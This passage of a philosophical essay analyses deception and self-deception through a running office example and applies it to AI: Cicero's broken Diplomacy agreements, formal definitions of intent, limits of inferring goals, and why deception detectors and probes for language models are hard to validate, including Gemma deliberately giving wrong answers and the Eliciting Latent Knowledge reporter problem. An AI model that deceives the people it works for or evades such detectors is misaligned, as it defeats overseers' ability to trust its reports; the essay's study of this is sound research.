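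The functional definition makes von Hippel and Trivers's hypothesis consistent, though it does not settle how much to blame Ana. If selection favoured self-deception because it misled other people, then a sincere statement that results from it can have the function of misleading. The same meaning of "deception" then covers both the lie and the sincere statement that replaces it.

Wehofsits prefers to separate self-deception and the deception of others in time. She discusses Roy Dings's example of Eleanor, who drops the names of famous authors to impress people so that their admiration will help her see herself as highly intellectual. Eleanor might at first deceive herself about this, later have to admit the truth, and then set out to fool other people instead. If she eventually forgot that she had been fooling them, their admiration could convince her again. She would never be deceiving herself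 and others about the same thing at the same time, but each kind of deception would have helped the other.

The evolutionary claim can be consistent and still be false. Experimenters can test whether people deceive themselves more when they have someone to persuade, and whether this makes them more persuasive. Positive results would show that self-deception can help people persuade others, but a trait can be useful for something without having evolved because of it. Wehofsits says that psychological studies support the link between self-deception and deceiving others, which is a weaker claim than the evolutionary one.

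Krstić denies that self-deception always brings a benefit. Some parents convince themselves that they are to blame for a child's death from leukaemia, which neither comforts them nor gains them anything from others. He also suggests that a trait may mislead its owner only because it evolved to mislead others. Some crayfish deter rivals with large claws that contain little muscle. These crayfish sometimes escalate fights as if they did not know how weak they were, risking serious injury. If they are deceived about their strength, which is far from certain, their error is a harmful by-product of a trait that deceives rivals. Von Hippel and Trivers's theory requires the reverse, that deceiving oneself helps to deceive others.

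### Honest forecasts that turn out wrong

In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances and then reveal their moves simultaneously, so anyone can break an agreement when that helps them. Cicero, a program Meta presented in 2022, played the game and negotiated with people in ordinary language. Its broken agreements have led to a dispute over whether a program can deceive by making sincere but mistaken forecasts of its own moves.

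Let f be the statement that the program will not attack its ally, and suppose that it sends the ally this message and attacks later. There are at least three ways this could have happened:

- It had already chosen the attack when it sent the message. This is the nearest equivalent of a lie.
- It had no plan to attack at the time, and changed its plan when a better move appeared. The message was accurate about the plan and wrong about the future.
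- Its forecasts of its own moves were regularly too friendly, and training had preserved this error because friendly forecasts made its messages more convincing.

Only the third is functional deception without anything like an intention to deceive. It has the same structure as habitual Ana's case, with training in place of her clients. Those who favour it for Cicero argue that a slightly wrong model of oneself is an easier way to be convincing than a worked-out lie. Their opponents think the program was simply reporting its current plan, and see no proof that it considered how its messages would affect other players. The broken agreement by itself fits all three descriptions. Establishing the third requires showing that the forecasts erred in a consistent direction and that training favoured them for that reason, and the argument from usefulness establishes neither.

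Deception without an intention to deceive is possible whether or not Cicero is an example of it. Ana can sincerely say "I'll work on it on Thursday" every week and be wrong each time. If the promise earns her goodwill that she would lose by predicting accurately, the error may persist for that reason. But someone who cannot predict her own conduct also plans badly, and partners who deal with her for years learn to discount her promises, which players have less time to do in a game of Diplomacy that lasts a few hours. If Ana got better at predicting herself and could foresee that she would spend Thursday at the beach, she could no longer excuse the promise as sincere, and would have to tell Ben about the beach or start lying.

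## What complete knowledge of behaviour would settle

So far Clara knows only what Ana said on Monday and that there was no report on Friday. Suppose she now learns everything Ana does, and everything Ana would do or say in any other circumstances, even when Ana thinks nobody is watching. Computer scientists call such a complete list of responses a policy. Clara still knows nothing about what goes on inside Ana or how Ana came to behave as she does.

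An observer who knows only what an agent has done is much worse off than Clara. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI system that has learned exactly how two treatments affect its usual patients. It must then treat people who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The system might be relying on either of two models of the world. The models agree about every result in the usual patients, so the system's behaviour so far is no evidence for one over the other. For the new patients, one model gives the two treatments success rates of 20% and 80%, and the other gives them 80% and 40%. The observer therefore cannot tell which treatment the system will choose. Clara can, because she knows the system's complete policy, which already includes that choice.

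### Belief and intention in a war game

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, define belief, intention and deception by what agents do and would do. A structural causal game is a diagram of who decides what, what each player sees before deciding, and how the decisions affect the outcome. In the formal definition, which *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) sets out, all chance comes from background variables. This makes it possible to hold luck fixed and ask what would have happened if something else had been different. The three definitions are:

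- **Belief.** An agent believes a statement if she acts as though she knows it is true, and would have acted differently if she had known it was false.
- **Intention.** An agent intends to influence something if that influence is the reason for her choice, so that she would have chosen differently if the effect had already been achieved.
- **Deception.** An agent deceives a target about a statement if she intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the statement although it is false, and she does not believe it.

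In the main example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends its position or retreats. The target sees this and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone), the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

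Let s be the statement that the signaller is strong, and suppose that it is in fact weak. The definitions then apply as follows:

1. The target believes s. It holds off, as it would if it knew s was true, and it would attack if it knew s was false.
2. The signaller intends to prevent an attack. Defending earns it 2 points. If the target were certain to hold off, retreating would earn it 3, so it would retreat.
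3. The signaller does not believe s, because it would defend whether or not s was true.

The weak signaller therefore deceives the target. A tennis umpire who calls a ball in when it was out does not deceive the player if he believes his call. A submarine crew that honestly reports the position of a minefield over a noisy channel does not deceive the other crew either, because it does not intend them to misunderstand.

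Step 3 oddly implies that a strong signaller does not believe it is strong, although it can see that it is, because it too would defend in either case. This happens because the definition uses only a single decision, which does not depend on the signaller's strength. Clara can do better because she knows what the signaller would do in other situations, for instance if someone offered it a private bet on its own strength.

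### Which Anas the definitions separate

Suppose that on Monday Ben must decide whether to leave the report with Ana or give it to someone else. Lying Ana says "Friday" to keep the work. She would tell him about the delay if he were going to leave the report with her whatever she said, so she intends to influence his decision. Ben acts as though he knows the report will be ready by Friday, and would have acted differently if he had known it would not. What Ana tells him does not depend on whether it will be ready by then, so she meets all the conditions for deception.

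The other three would still say "Friday" if Ben's decision were settled, so none of them intends to bring it about, and none deceives him. Clara has to use the definition of belief to tell the three apart. Mistaken Ana believes p, because she would have told Ben about a delay if she had known of one. Habitual Ana may believe p for the same reason, or she may be so used to naming the earliest date that she would have named it even if she had known of a delay, in which case she does not believe p.

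The definition gives conflicting answers about whether self-deceived Ana believes p. If she had known for certain that the report would be late, she would have told Ben, so judging by what she says, she believes p. But she has kept her weekend free, which she would not do if she knew that p was true, so judging by that decision, she does not believe p. Ward and colleagues' examples don't raise the question of which decision should count, because each player makes only one.

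They also equate belief with acceptance, which means acting as though a statement is true. This suits their purpose, since a player who wants to influence another cares mostly about what the other will do. Equating the two leaves no separate place for what Ana believes about her own beliefs, except as something that would show in other decisions.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined the test for intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been at least as good for her, had it also been certain to produce that outcome. The weak signaller passes this test because she gets 2 points for defending and would get 3 for retreating without an attack. Side effects fail the test. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would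 leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still burn it down if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

This calculation requires the agent's own beliefs and utilities, which Clara does not have. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version, which depends only on whether the agent would behave differently if the outcome were certain. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every change in its environment and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They admit that, under the second version, anything that adapts its behaviour may also count as having intentions, which would include a great many systems.

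One demonstration by Ward and colleagues shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended him to learn how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the text with C-4 until the user named it, or that the name changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. Clara has to allow for similar effects. If Ana finds out that Ben will leave the report with her whatever she says, she may also conclude that he trusts her, and become more candid for that reason.

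### Two meanings of "functional"

Ward and colleagues call their definitions functional because they depend on how agents behave, whereas functional deception in Artiga and Paternotte's sense depends on why Ana came to behave as she does. The behavioural definition of belief concerns what she would do if things were different now. Deception in a structural causal game still requires an intention and the lack of a belief, even though an observer identifies both from behaviour.

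By the behavioural test, the firefly that lures males of another species intends a male's approach only if she would stop flashing when he was certain to come anyway, and she may not be that flexible. Habitual Ana, like the firefly, may deceive Ben in the functional sense but not by the behavioural test. A machine that came together by pure chance and responded just like the weak signaller would deceive its target by the behavioural definition. It would not do so in the functional sense, because on the etiological account nothing it did would have a function without a history.

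### Opposite goals, the same behaviour

These definitions assume that an agent's choices show what she is after. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a complete policy would reveal without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner F, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. If π is her policy, an observer who wants to know her goals has to find the right pair among those for which

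F(R) = π

For the smallest example, let Ana have only two possible answers to Ben's question.

| Planner | Reward for "Friday" | Reward for "late" | How she chooses | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | "Friday" |
| Perverse minimiser | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | "Friday" |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Says "Friday" whatever the rewards | "Friday" |

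The maximiser would like to say "Friday". The minimiser would rather say "late", but always does what she wants least. Watching them in more situations does not help, because in every situation the action with the highest value of R has the lowest value of −R. The same trick works for any planner. If −F is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that (−F)(R) = F(−R), then

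(−F)(−R) = F(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Ana's behaviour alone therefore rules out no goal.

Lying Ana therefore has a perverse double, who wants Ben to know the truth but in every situation does whatever serves that wish worst. Both have the same policy, so Clara would find no difference between them in any test, including tests for belief and intention. On Dennett's view, there may be no difference to find. His "intentional stance" treats a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps to predict what it does, and describing Ana as her double would not improve the predictions. The post *preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts this with a "preference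 stance", which people take to find out what someone wants so that they can satisfy it. Anyone with that purpose needs to know whether Ana got what she wanted when Ben believed her.

The same behaviour can also fit different goals paired with different beliefs, even if the person is acting sensibly. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to lose, to flatter him with a big win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

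Knowing more about behaviour would help distinguish the two Alices, though not Ana and her double. Clara can ask what Alice would do if she saw Bob's hand and it was weak. The Alice who wants money would call, and the Alice who wants to please him would fold. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such observations would settle the matter in practice for a human Alice, but point out that judging people this way already assumes a great deal about how they choose.

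### Does simplicity favour the right goals?

By Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of complexity, the perverse double is about as simple as the original pair of planner and reward function, though most people would dismiss it as needlessly complicated. The measure is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair, and turning an ordinary pair into its double takes only a short instruction to reverse two signs.

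They also argue that the explanation we would accept as reasonable is longer than some absurd ones. The indifferent planner contains little besides the policy, whereas a reasonable explanation must also say which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this as a bias has to include its size in each case. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements, so some of this information does not come from the policy.

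This argument is the weaker of the two. The shortest program that produces Ana's policy may well work by calculating what her real goals and habits of thought would lead her to do. An indifferent planner would then have to contain that program, and would be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally against this possibility and call their claim a conjecture. They show that counting running time as well as length does not remove the problem, though for some of the absurd pairs they need an extra assumption.

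The argument about the double is harder to answer. A critic can point out that physicists could add two minus signs to any law of nature, and that nobody gives up on simplicity for that reason. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short post about the paper, compares general relativity with a theory on which invisible angels push particles as the equations require. Physicists can ignore the angels because the predictions are the same, but someone who wants to help Ana needs to know whether she has R or −R, because what helps a woman with one would frustrate a woman with the other.

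Which explanation needs a few extra symbols depends on the programming language, so the extra symbols give the critic little reason to prefer the ordinary Ana. In a language with a command for finding the smallest number in a list but none for the largest, the minimiser has the shorter program. The double is implausible because we assume that people mostly try to get what they want, and that assumption does not follow from simplicity alone.

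### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and nobody can derive them from observations alone. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. The definitions of intention used for the war game also contain a normative assumption. They extend a definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. According to *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), that earlier definition assumes that the actor has a utility for every outcome and maximises it.

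Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour often make the milder assumption of Boltzmann rationality, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as a form of noisy optimality. The agent makes mistakes, but the worse an action is for her, the less likely she is to choose it. This assumption excludes the perverse minimiser, but it works badly when mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose Ana really wants to spend Thursdays working on the report, but goes to the beach every time. Random error would not produce the same mistake every week, so an observer who assumes random error will conclude that she prefers the beach.

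The observer could instead build Ana's weakness into the planner. Perhaps she discounts the future hyperbolically, giving so much weight to the present that on Monday she prefers to work on Thursday, but when Thursday comes she prefers the beach. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that even then, the behaviour of agents who discount like this generally does not reveal enough about their reward to identify the policy that would be best by their own preferences.

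Knowing what the agent wants helps more. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an observer cannot infer both preferences and beliefs from behaviour without further restrictions, but knowing the reward makes it easier to recover the beliefs. Professional tennis players presumably serve to win, so researchers modelled the server's reward as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then infer how servers thought their choice of serve affected their chances.

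A short list of candidates also helps in identifying motives, though it helps less with the rest of an agent's outlook. In *Which Truths to Tell* (Starace, 2026), a program analysed how language models played characters in an adventure game. It correctly identified a character's motive from four options 98–100% of the time, but the character's moral outlook from nine options only 49% of the time.

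### Four tests for four women

Clara can treat Ana like a tennis player, assuming that Ana prefers more money to less and does not act against her own wishes. She then looks up how each Ana would respond to four tests. To make the comparison as hard as possible, suppose that habitual Ana sincerely believes p. Suppose also that no Ana expects anyone to find out how she responds, so lying Ana has no reason to keep up her story.

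| Test | Lying | Mistaken | Self-deceived | Habitual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bets:** even money on p | Bets against | Bets on p | Bets on p if the stake is small, refuses if it is large | Bets on p |
| **Changed incentives:** the date no longer affects who gets the work | Names a later date | Says "Friday" | Says "Friday" | Says "Friday" at first, but the habit fades over the years |
| **Surprise:** no report on Friday | Carries on as planned | Rushes to find out what went wrong | Carries on as planned, with an excuse ready | Rushes to find out what went wrong |
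| **Preparation:** the coming weekend | Keeps it free for work | Books a trip | Keeps it free for work | Books a trip |

The responses separate the six possible pairs as follows:

| Pair | Bets | Changed incentives | Surprise | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying and mistaken | Separated | Separated | Separated | Separated |
| Lying and self-deceived | Separated | Separated | Alike | Alike |
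| Lying and habitual | Separated | Separated | Separated | Separated |
| Mistaken and self-deceived | Separated only at large stakes | Alike | Separated | Separated |
| Mistaken and habitual | Alike | Separated only over years | Alike | Alike |
| Self-deceived and habitual | Separated only at large stakes | Separated only over years | Separated | Separated |

Lying Ana is the easiest to identify, because she knows what she is hiding and stops hiding it when she no longer benefits. Self-deceived Ana makes the same preparations, so Clara could not tell the two apart from their diaries alone. She could distinguish them by asking what each would say if she had nothing to gain from Ben.

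Mistaken Ana and habitual Ana respond alike to everything Clara could try that week and differ only in what they would do over a long time. If naming early dates stopped winning work, habitual Ana would slowly stop naming them, while mistaken Ana would go on trusting her colleague until he let her down. Even then, Clara could not quite tell whether the habit has the function of misleading, because she would know only which rewards would sustain it from now on. Ana might have picked it up from a cheerful first employer and kept it for years before any client cared about dates.

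All of these results depend on the assumption about money and wishes. Without it, Clara could not tell the liar from an Ana who believed p but wanted to lose money, because both would bet against p. The entries for self-deceived Ana are less certain than the rest. She might refuse a large bet simply because she dislikes risk. If Mijović-Prelec and Prelec are right that people do things to reassure themselves, she might take even a large bet on p because it would make her feel confident.

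The tests also don't settle which account of self-deception fits her. If she believes p to a degree of 0.7, as Mele's account allows, she should pay up to about 70p for a ticket that is worth £1 if the report is on time, however Clara words the offer. But if she would pay 90p when Clara presents the ticket as a show of confidence, and only 20p when Clara presents it as a plain gamble on the colleague's data, no single degree of belief explains both prices. She might believe both p and ¬p and be guided by one or the other depending on the wording, or she might believe only ¬p and wrongly think she believes p. Either way, she would reassure Ben, pay the same two prices and keep her weekend free.

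## What knowledge of the inner states would add

Suppose Clara now learns every physical fact about Ana. She knows the state of every cell in Ana's brain, all the light and sound that ever reached Ana, and what would have happened inside her if something had been different. These facts include everything Clara already knew about how Ana behaves and would behave. But none of them is stated in terms of beliefs, desires or intentions, so Clara still has to work out which ones Ana has.

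The philosopher David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, posed this problem about a man called Karl. The interpreter starts with P, the whole truth about Karl as a physical system, including his past and the causal connections between his parts. She must work out from P what Karl believes and desires, and what his sentences mean. Lewis was asking how the physical facts determine these other facts, not how anyone could work them out in practice. The interpreter is only a device for dramatising that question. He assumed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe or want, so if P leaves a question about Karl's beliefs open, no further fact would answer it.

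### Six principles

Lewis thought the link between P and Karl's mind comes from what everyone already knows about people. He stated this knowledge as six principles, which hold "for the most part, more or less".

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires roughly what we would, given his evidence and upbringing. |
| Rationalisation | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. |
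| Truthfulness | He and the people he talks to try to say only what is true, and expect this of each other. |
| Generativity | The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules. |
| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes. |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours. |

Truthfulness already involves several orders of belief. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl wants to say it only if there is a lion, and believes that his partners want the same. When he hears it, he believes there is a lion. He also believes that they expect all this of him, or at least do not expect the contrary. A liar relies on this pattern, because Ben would not believe anything Ana said unless he thought she followed it too.

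The principle of manifestation has an exception for people with a special reason for "deception or secrecy". This could make Clara's reasoning circular, because she cannot infer Ana's beliefs from Ana's statements until she knows whether Ana has a reason to deceive, and that depends on what Ana believes and wants. In one method Lewis describes, the interpreter starts with a guess based on charity, sets aside the statements that Karl might have a reason to falsify, infers his beliefs from the rest, and repeats until the answer stops changing. Lewis preferred to treat speech at first as mere movement and sound. The interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that best explain all of Karl's behaviour, given the evidence he has had, and only then works out what his sentences mean.

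Clara can use the second method to identify the liar without trusting anything Ana says. Lying Ana has looked at a folder with half the data missing, and anyone who had seen it would believe that the report will be late. She makes the sound "Friday" when Ben has work to give her, and would make a different sound if he had none. The best explanation is that she believes ¬p and wants the work. Mistaken Ana makes the same sound, but she has heard a promise from a colleague who has never been late, so Clara applies the principle of charity and concludes that Ana believes p.

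The principles also exclude the perverse double, who wants Ben to know the truth but always does what she wants least. Looking inside Ana's head would not have excluded this double. Suppose Clara finds a quantity in Ana's brain that takes a value for each possible action, and Ana always performs the action with the highest value. Clara could say that this quantity is Ana's reward and Ana maximises it, or that its negative is the reward and Ana minimises it. Nothing in the brain marks which of the two is the reward. Lewis answers that the six principles partly define "belief" and "desire", so a state that always led Ana away from an outcome would not be a desire for it. Armstrong and Mindermann could accept this and still point out that Clara did not get the definition from P.

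### The omniscient interpreter

Donald Davidson, whose work on interpretation Lewis drew on, thought that charity has the stronger consequence that nobody can be wrong about most things. In an argument that the philosopher Andrew Ward (1989) discusses in *Skepticism and Davidson's Omniscient Interpreter Argument*, Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows everything. If someone could be massively mistaken, this interpreter could correctly describe her that way. Davidson held that this is impossible, because we can interpret only people who share most of our beliefs. False beliefs make it harder to say what a person is thinking about. If Ana thought that reports grow on trees, that Friday is a colour and that Ben is a town, we would have little reason to say that any of her beliefs concerned Ben's report. Here "most" refers to the beliefs at the centre of the network rather than to a number,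 since a person may have infinitely many true beliefs and infinitely many false ones.

Jonathan Bennett objected that an interpreter whose own beliefs were mostly false could understand someone who shared them. Colin McGinn added that a belief may get its content from its place in a network of beliefs even if the whole network is false. Ward concedes McGinn's point and rebuilds the argument, in a form that he says is not the usual one:

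1. The sceptic grants that there could be a speaker with all and only true beliefs.
2. If we could not, even in principle, interpret her, we would have no reason to count her as a speaker.
3. Interpreting her requires that we share a coherent system of beliefs with her.
4. Her beliefs are true, so most of ours are true as well.

The third step is the doubtful one, because Clara can know exactly what Ana wrongly believes without believing it herself. Lewis's version of charity requires less than Davidson's, since it lets an interpreter attribute any error she would have made herself on the same evidence. On Lewis's version, someone whom others have misled all her life can be wrong about a great deal. Even if Davidson's argument works, it hardly restricts the errors Clara can attribute to Ana, because Ana could be wrong about the report and much of her own mind while most of her other beliefs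 were true.

### Charity and irrational beliefs

Ben's false belief about the report is reasonable, since he relied on someone he had no cause to doubt. Self-deceived Ana's belief is unreasonable, because she skimmed one warning and left another unopened, and this makes her hard to interpret charitably. In Ana's place, Clara would believe that the report will be late. If she assumes that Ana believes this too, she must also assume that Ana had some reason for telling Ben otherwise, and Ana starts to look like a liar. Or Clara may decide that Ana took in so little of the first message that p was still sensible to believe, and then Ana looks honestly mistaken. Both interpretations make Ana more rational by leaving out her self-deception.

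Davidson recognised the difficulty. *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* quotes his warning that if we explain irrationality too well, we turn it into "a concealed form of rationality", but if we attribute incoherence too freely, we lose the background of rationality that allows us to call anything irrational. His solution was to divide the mind into parts that are each fairly rational. Masako Ota (2005), in *不合理な信念はいかにして説明されるか?* ("How can irrational beliefs be explained?"), objects that this seems inconsistent with holism, the view that a belief has its content only through its connections with many others. A belief separated from the others by such a division would presumably lose those connections. Davidson's defenders can reply that the parts may overlap. Ana's belief that the report will be late and her belief that it will be on time can both draw on what she knows about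 reports, Fridays and Ben.

Clara can attribute self-deception to Ana only because a charitable interpretation also has to fit everything else Ana does. If Clara calls her a liar, she cannot easily explain why Ana bets small sums on p when nobody will find out. If she calls her honestly mistaken, she has to explain the free weekend and the unopened message. Attributing one lapse of reason to Ana may explain her behavior better than attributing several smaller oddities.

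But charity then favours some accounts of self-deception over others. The traditional account attributes to Ana both a contradiction and an intention to bring it about, so a charitable interpreter will try it last. Its defenders can fairly object that this preference comes from the method of interpretation rather than from anything in Ana's brain. Lewis would probably answer that there is no other way to settle what she believes.

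### Is there always a fact to find?

Lewis expected some questions about belief and desire to have no answer. Sometimes no interpretation satisfies all the principles, and several imperfect ones fit about equally well. He gives the confused desires of a compulsive thief as one example.

Several interpretations may fit self-deceived Ana equally well. Suppose that three do. In one she believes p, in another she believes ¬p, and in the third she believes ¬p while believing that she believes p. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, suggests two ways to describe someone in this position. We can attribute to her only what all the interpretations share, in which case Ana wants the report to be ready but has no definite belief about whether it will be. Or, "more daringly", we can attribute to her everything that any of them contains. She then believes both p and ¬p, as the traditional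 account requires, although no single interpretation includes both beliefs.

Lewis denied that two interpretations could both satisfy the principles perfectly and still differ about what Karl believes. He said that a proof that this could happen would show that we had not yet found all the principles. He called this a credo and had no proof of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces the thesis of indeterminacy to W. V. Quine and describes it as the claim that there is never one uniquely correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

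Ordinary beliefs can also be indeterminate, in a milder way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes someone who arrives at the office without his keycard and says that he left it at home. He may believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, and there may be no fact about which of these he believes. This can matter in judging whether someone lied. If Ana promises Ben that a report will be "ready by Friday" but expects to send him half a draft just before midnight that day, she may have no definite belief about whether it will be "ready by Friday". Clara could know everything about Ana's brain and still be unable to say whether Ana believed her own promise.

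### An inner state has no label

Clara's next difficulty is matching the attitudes she has attributed to Ana with states of Ana's brain. Lewis's postscripts give a simple example of such matching. A certain electronic state of a Texas Instruments 58C calculator is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17. The state counts as having that number in the register because of what causes it and what it causes in calculators of this model, not because of any label inside the calculator. A defective calculator in which the state has unusual effects still has that number in register 17.

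Lewis thought the same could be true of people. Suppose that a certain brain state makes most people plan for a late report and tell others that it will be late. In Ana, it affects her plans but not what she says. If Clara studies only Ana, she has little reason to choose between calling the state a belief and a habit of caution. But if in people generally the state is the belief that the report will be late, it is that belief in Ana too. So Clara has to examine other people's brains as well as Ana's to decide.

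Suppose Clara also finds a second state, which makes Ana say "Friday is fine". It may be Ana's belief that the report will be on time, or her belief that she believes this. To tell which, Clara can look at what else the state affects. If it also leads Ana to promise the client a meeting on Monday and to stop looking for other data, it functions like a belief about the report. If it affects only her answers to questions about what she thinks, it functions more like a belief about herself. Behaviour alone would not have given Clara this evidence, because it did not show whether one state or two lay behind Ana's inconsistent choices. But a state could have some effects of each kind, and then neither label would fit well.

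Researchers who study language models, programs that produce text, face the same problem with inner states they can measure exactly. Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, explains a common method. Researchers give a model many true and false statements, record the pattern of numbers that each one produces inside it, and train a second program, called a probe, to tell from the pattern whether the statement was true. If the probe succeeds, the pattern is a candidate for the model's belief. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four tests for such candidates:

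- **Accuracy:** the pattern marks mostly true statements in areas where the model gives competent answers.
- **Coherence:** it does not mark both a statement and its negation as true.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its answers.

A belief differs from a mere correlation mainly in that it affects what a person says and does. A pattern in Ana's brain might appear whenever she reads a true sentence only because true sentences tend to sound familiar. If changing the pattern did not change what she said or did, the pattern would not be what she believed.

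### When observers can see everything

Researchers can inspect every number inside a language model, whereas nobody has complete physical knowledge of a person. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind nevertheless argue that nobody can yet establish whether a detector of deliberate deception works. To test one, researchers need examples they already know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest. Their case studies show how easily someone could mislabel an example.

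In an example from MASK, a test of honesty, the instructions tell the model that it is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. After an incident that nobody else knows about, the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was. MASK would count this as dishonest, but Gemini also described the agent's rigid posture and steady gaze, as if it were writing a story, and a novelist does not deceive her readers when a character lies. When Smith and colleagues asked what job the person who wrote such instructions probably had, Gemini very often named researchers in AI safety or machine learning, which it seldom did for instructions from real users. They admit, though, that the model may have considered whether the scene was real only because they asked.

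In another case, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and they found it very hard to make it stop, whereas in the MASK scenes, telling the model that it could stop role-playing was almost always enough. They conclude that the instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so that its false answers were honest. They reject the alternative, that Gemini was just following orders, because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. This is fair evidence but not decisive, since a model told to pretend has more room to step out of the role than one told flatly that it is Qwen.

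In the last case, a user asked a multiple-choice question about a virus and wanted a single letter as the answer. He said that a correct answer would help him make a biological weapon and a wrong one would ruin his project. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan. Someone who wanted him to believe the wrong answer would probably not add this. Perhaps Gemma was trying to compromise between refusing and obeying. It may also have been trying to deceive him and been unable to leave out its usual disclaimer.

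In each case the false words were closer to fiction, honest error or open refusal than to a lie, though a careless observer might have called them one. Smith and colleagues trace the difficulty of telling the difference to how belief, desire and action are connected, since knowing two usually helps an observer infer the third. Clara can safely assume that Ana wants money and rest, and can compare what Ana says about her weekend with what she does about it. Observers are unsure of both a chatbot's beliefs and its goals, and nearly all it does is produce more words. Its apparent beliefs also change much more easily with the context than a person's do.

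Researchers who try to give a model a belief still have to find out whether the model holds it, using the same uncertain methods as before. They can write documents about an invented world in which some claim is true and train the model on them. Smith and colleagues cite a study which found that this sometimes implants the belief and sometimes fails, especially if the claim is implausible.

### Could observers settle for simple facts?

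A critic might reply that researchers don't need a general theory of how attitudes correspond to inner states. If they can find the state in which a model stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France, they can flag every case where that state is present but the model's output contradicts that fact. Such a detector would be useful even if it covered only some beliefs.

This is a reasonable research plan, but success with Paris may not extend to the beliefs that matter most in deception. A model could store a fact about a capital city in advance, but it would have to work out whether a particular program has a security flaw. Ana also had to work out her belief about the report, from a missing folder and a few messages. Smith and colleagues point out that looking for known falsehoods brings back the problems of role-play and changed beliefs. They expect that a detector of known falsehoods,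 combined with follow-up questions, could catch deliberate deception because a deceiver must be able to state falsehoods knowingly. But Ana can mislead Ben by truthfully telling him what her colleague promised, and the detector would miss this unless a follow-up question led her to lie.

There may also be no separate state to find. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, in which a player moves one piece out of the way so that another can attack. A program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations may make such attacks often enough for an opponent to expect them. But it finds each one through a separate search, and no part of it represents the idea of a discovered attack. Similarly, Ana might reliably mislead Ben without having any single brain state that we could call an intention to mislead him. On Smith and colleagues' view of belief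 and desire, she could still have that intention if attributing it to her helped to predict what she would do, so Clara could not rule it out just by failing to find such a state.

### What a system knows and what a person would conclude

Training a program to translate inner states into plain answers creates a further problem, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu discuss in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose an AI system manages a company's accounts, and its owners want a second program, a reporter, to read its inner states and answer questions about the money. They train the reporter on cases where auditors have supplied the answers. The reporter could learn to give those answers in at least two ways, by reporting what the system knows or by working out what the auditors would conclude from the records.

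As long as the auditors are right, a reporter that translates the system's knowledge gives the same answers as one that imitates the auditors, so good results in training do not show which method a reporter has learned. Their answers differ when someone forges a record so well that only the system detects the forgery. Asked whether the money is there, the translator answers no and the imitator answers yes. If the auditors accepted any forgeries during training, the imitator would have scored better. A probe could similarly learn to recognise what people generally accept instead of what the model treats as true.

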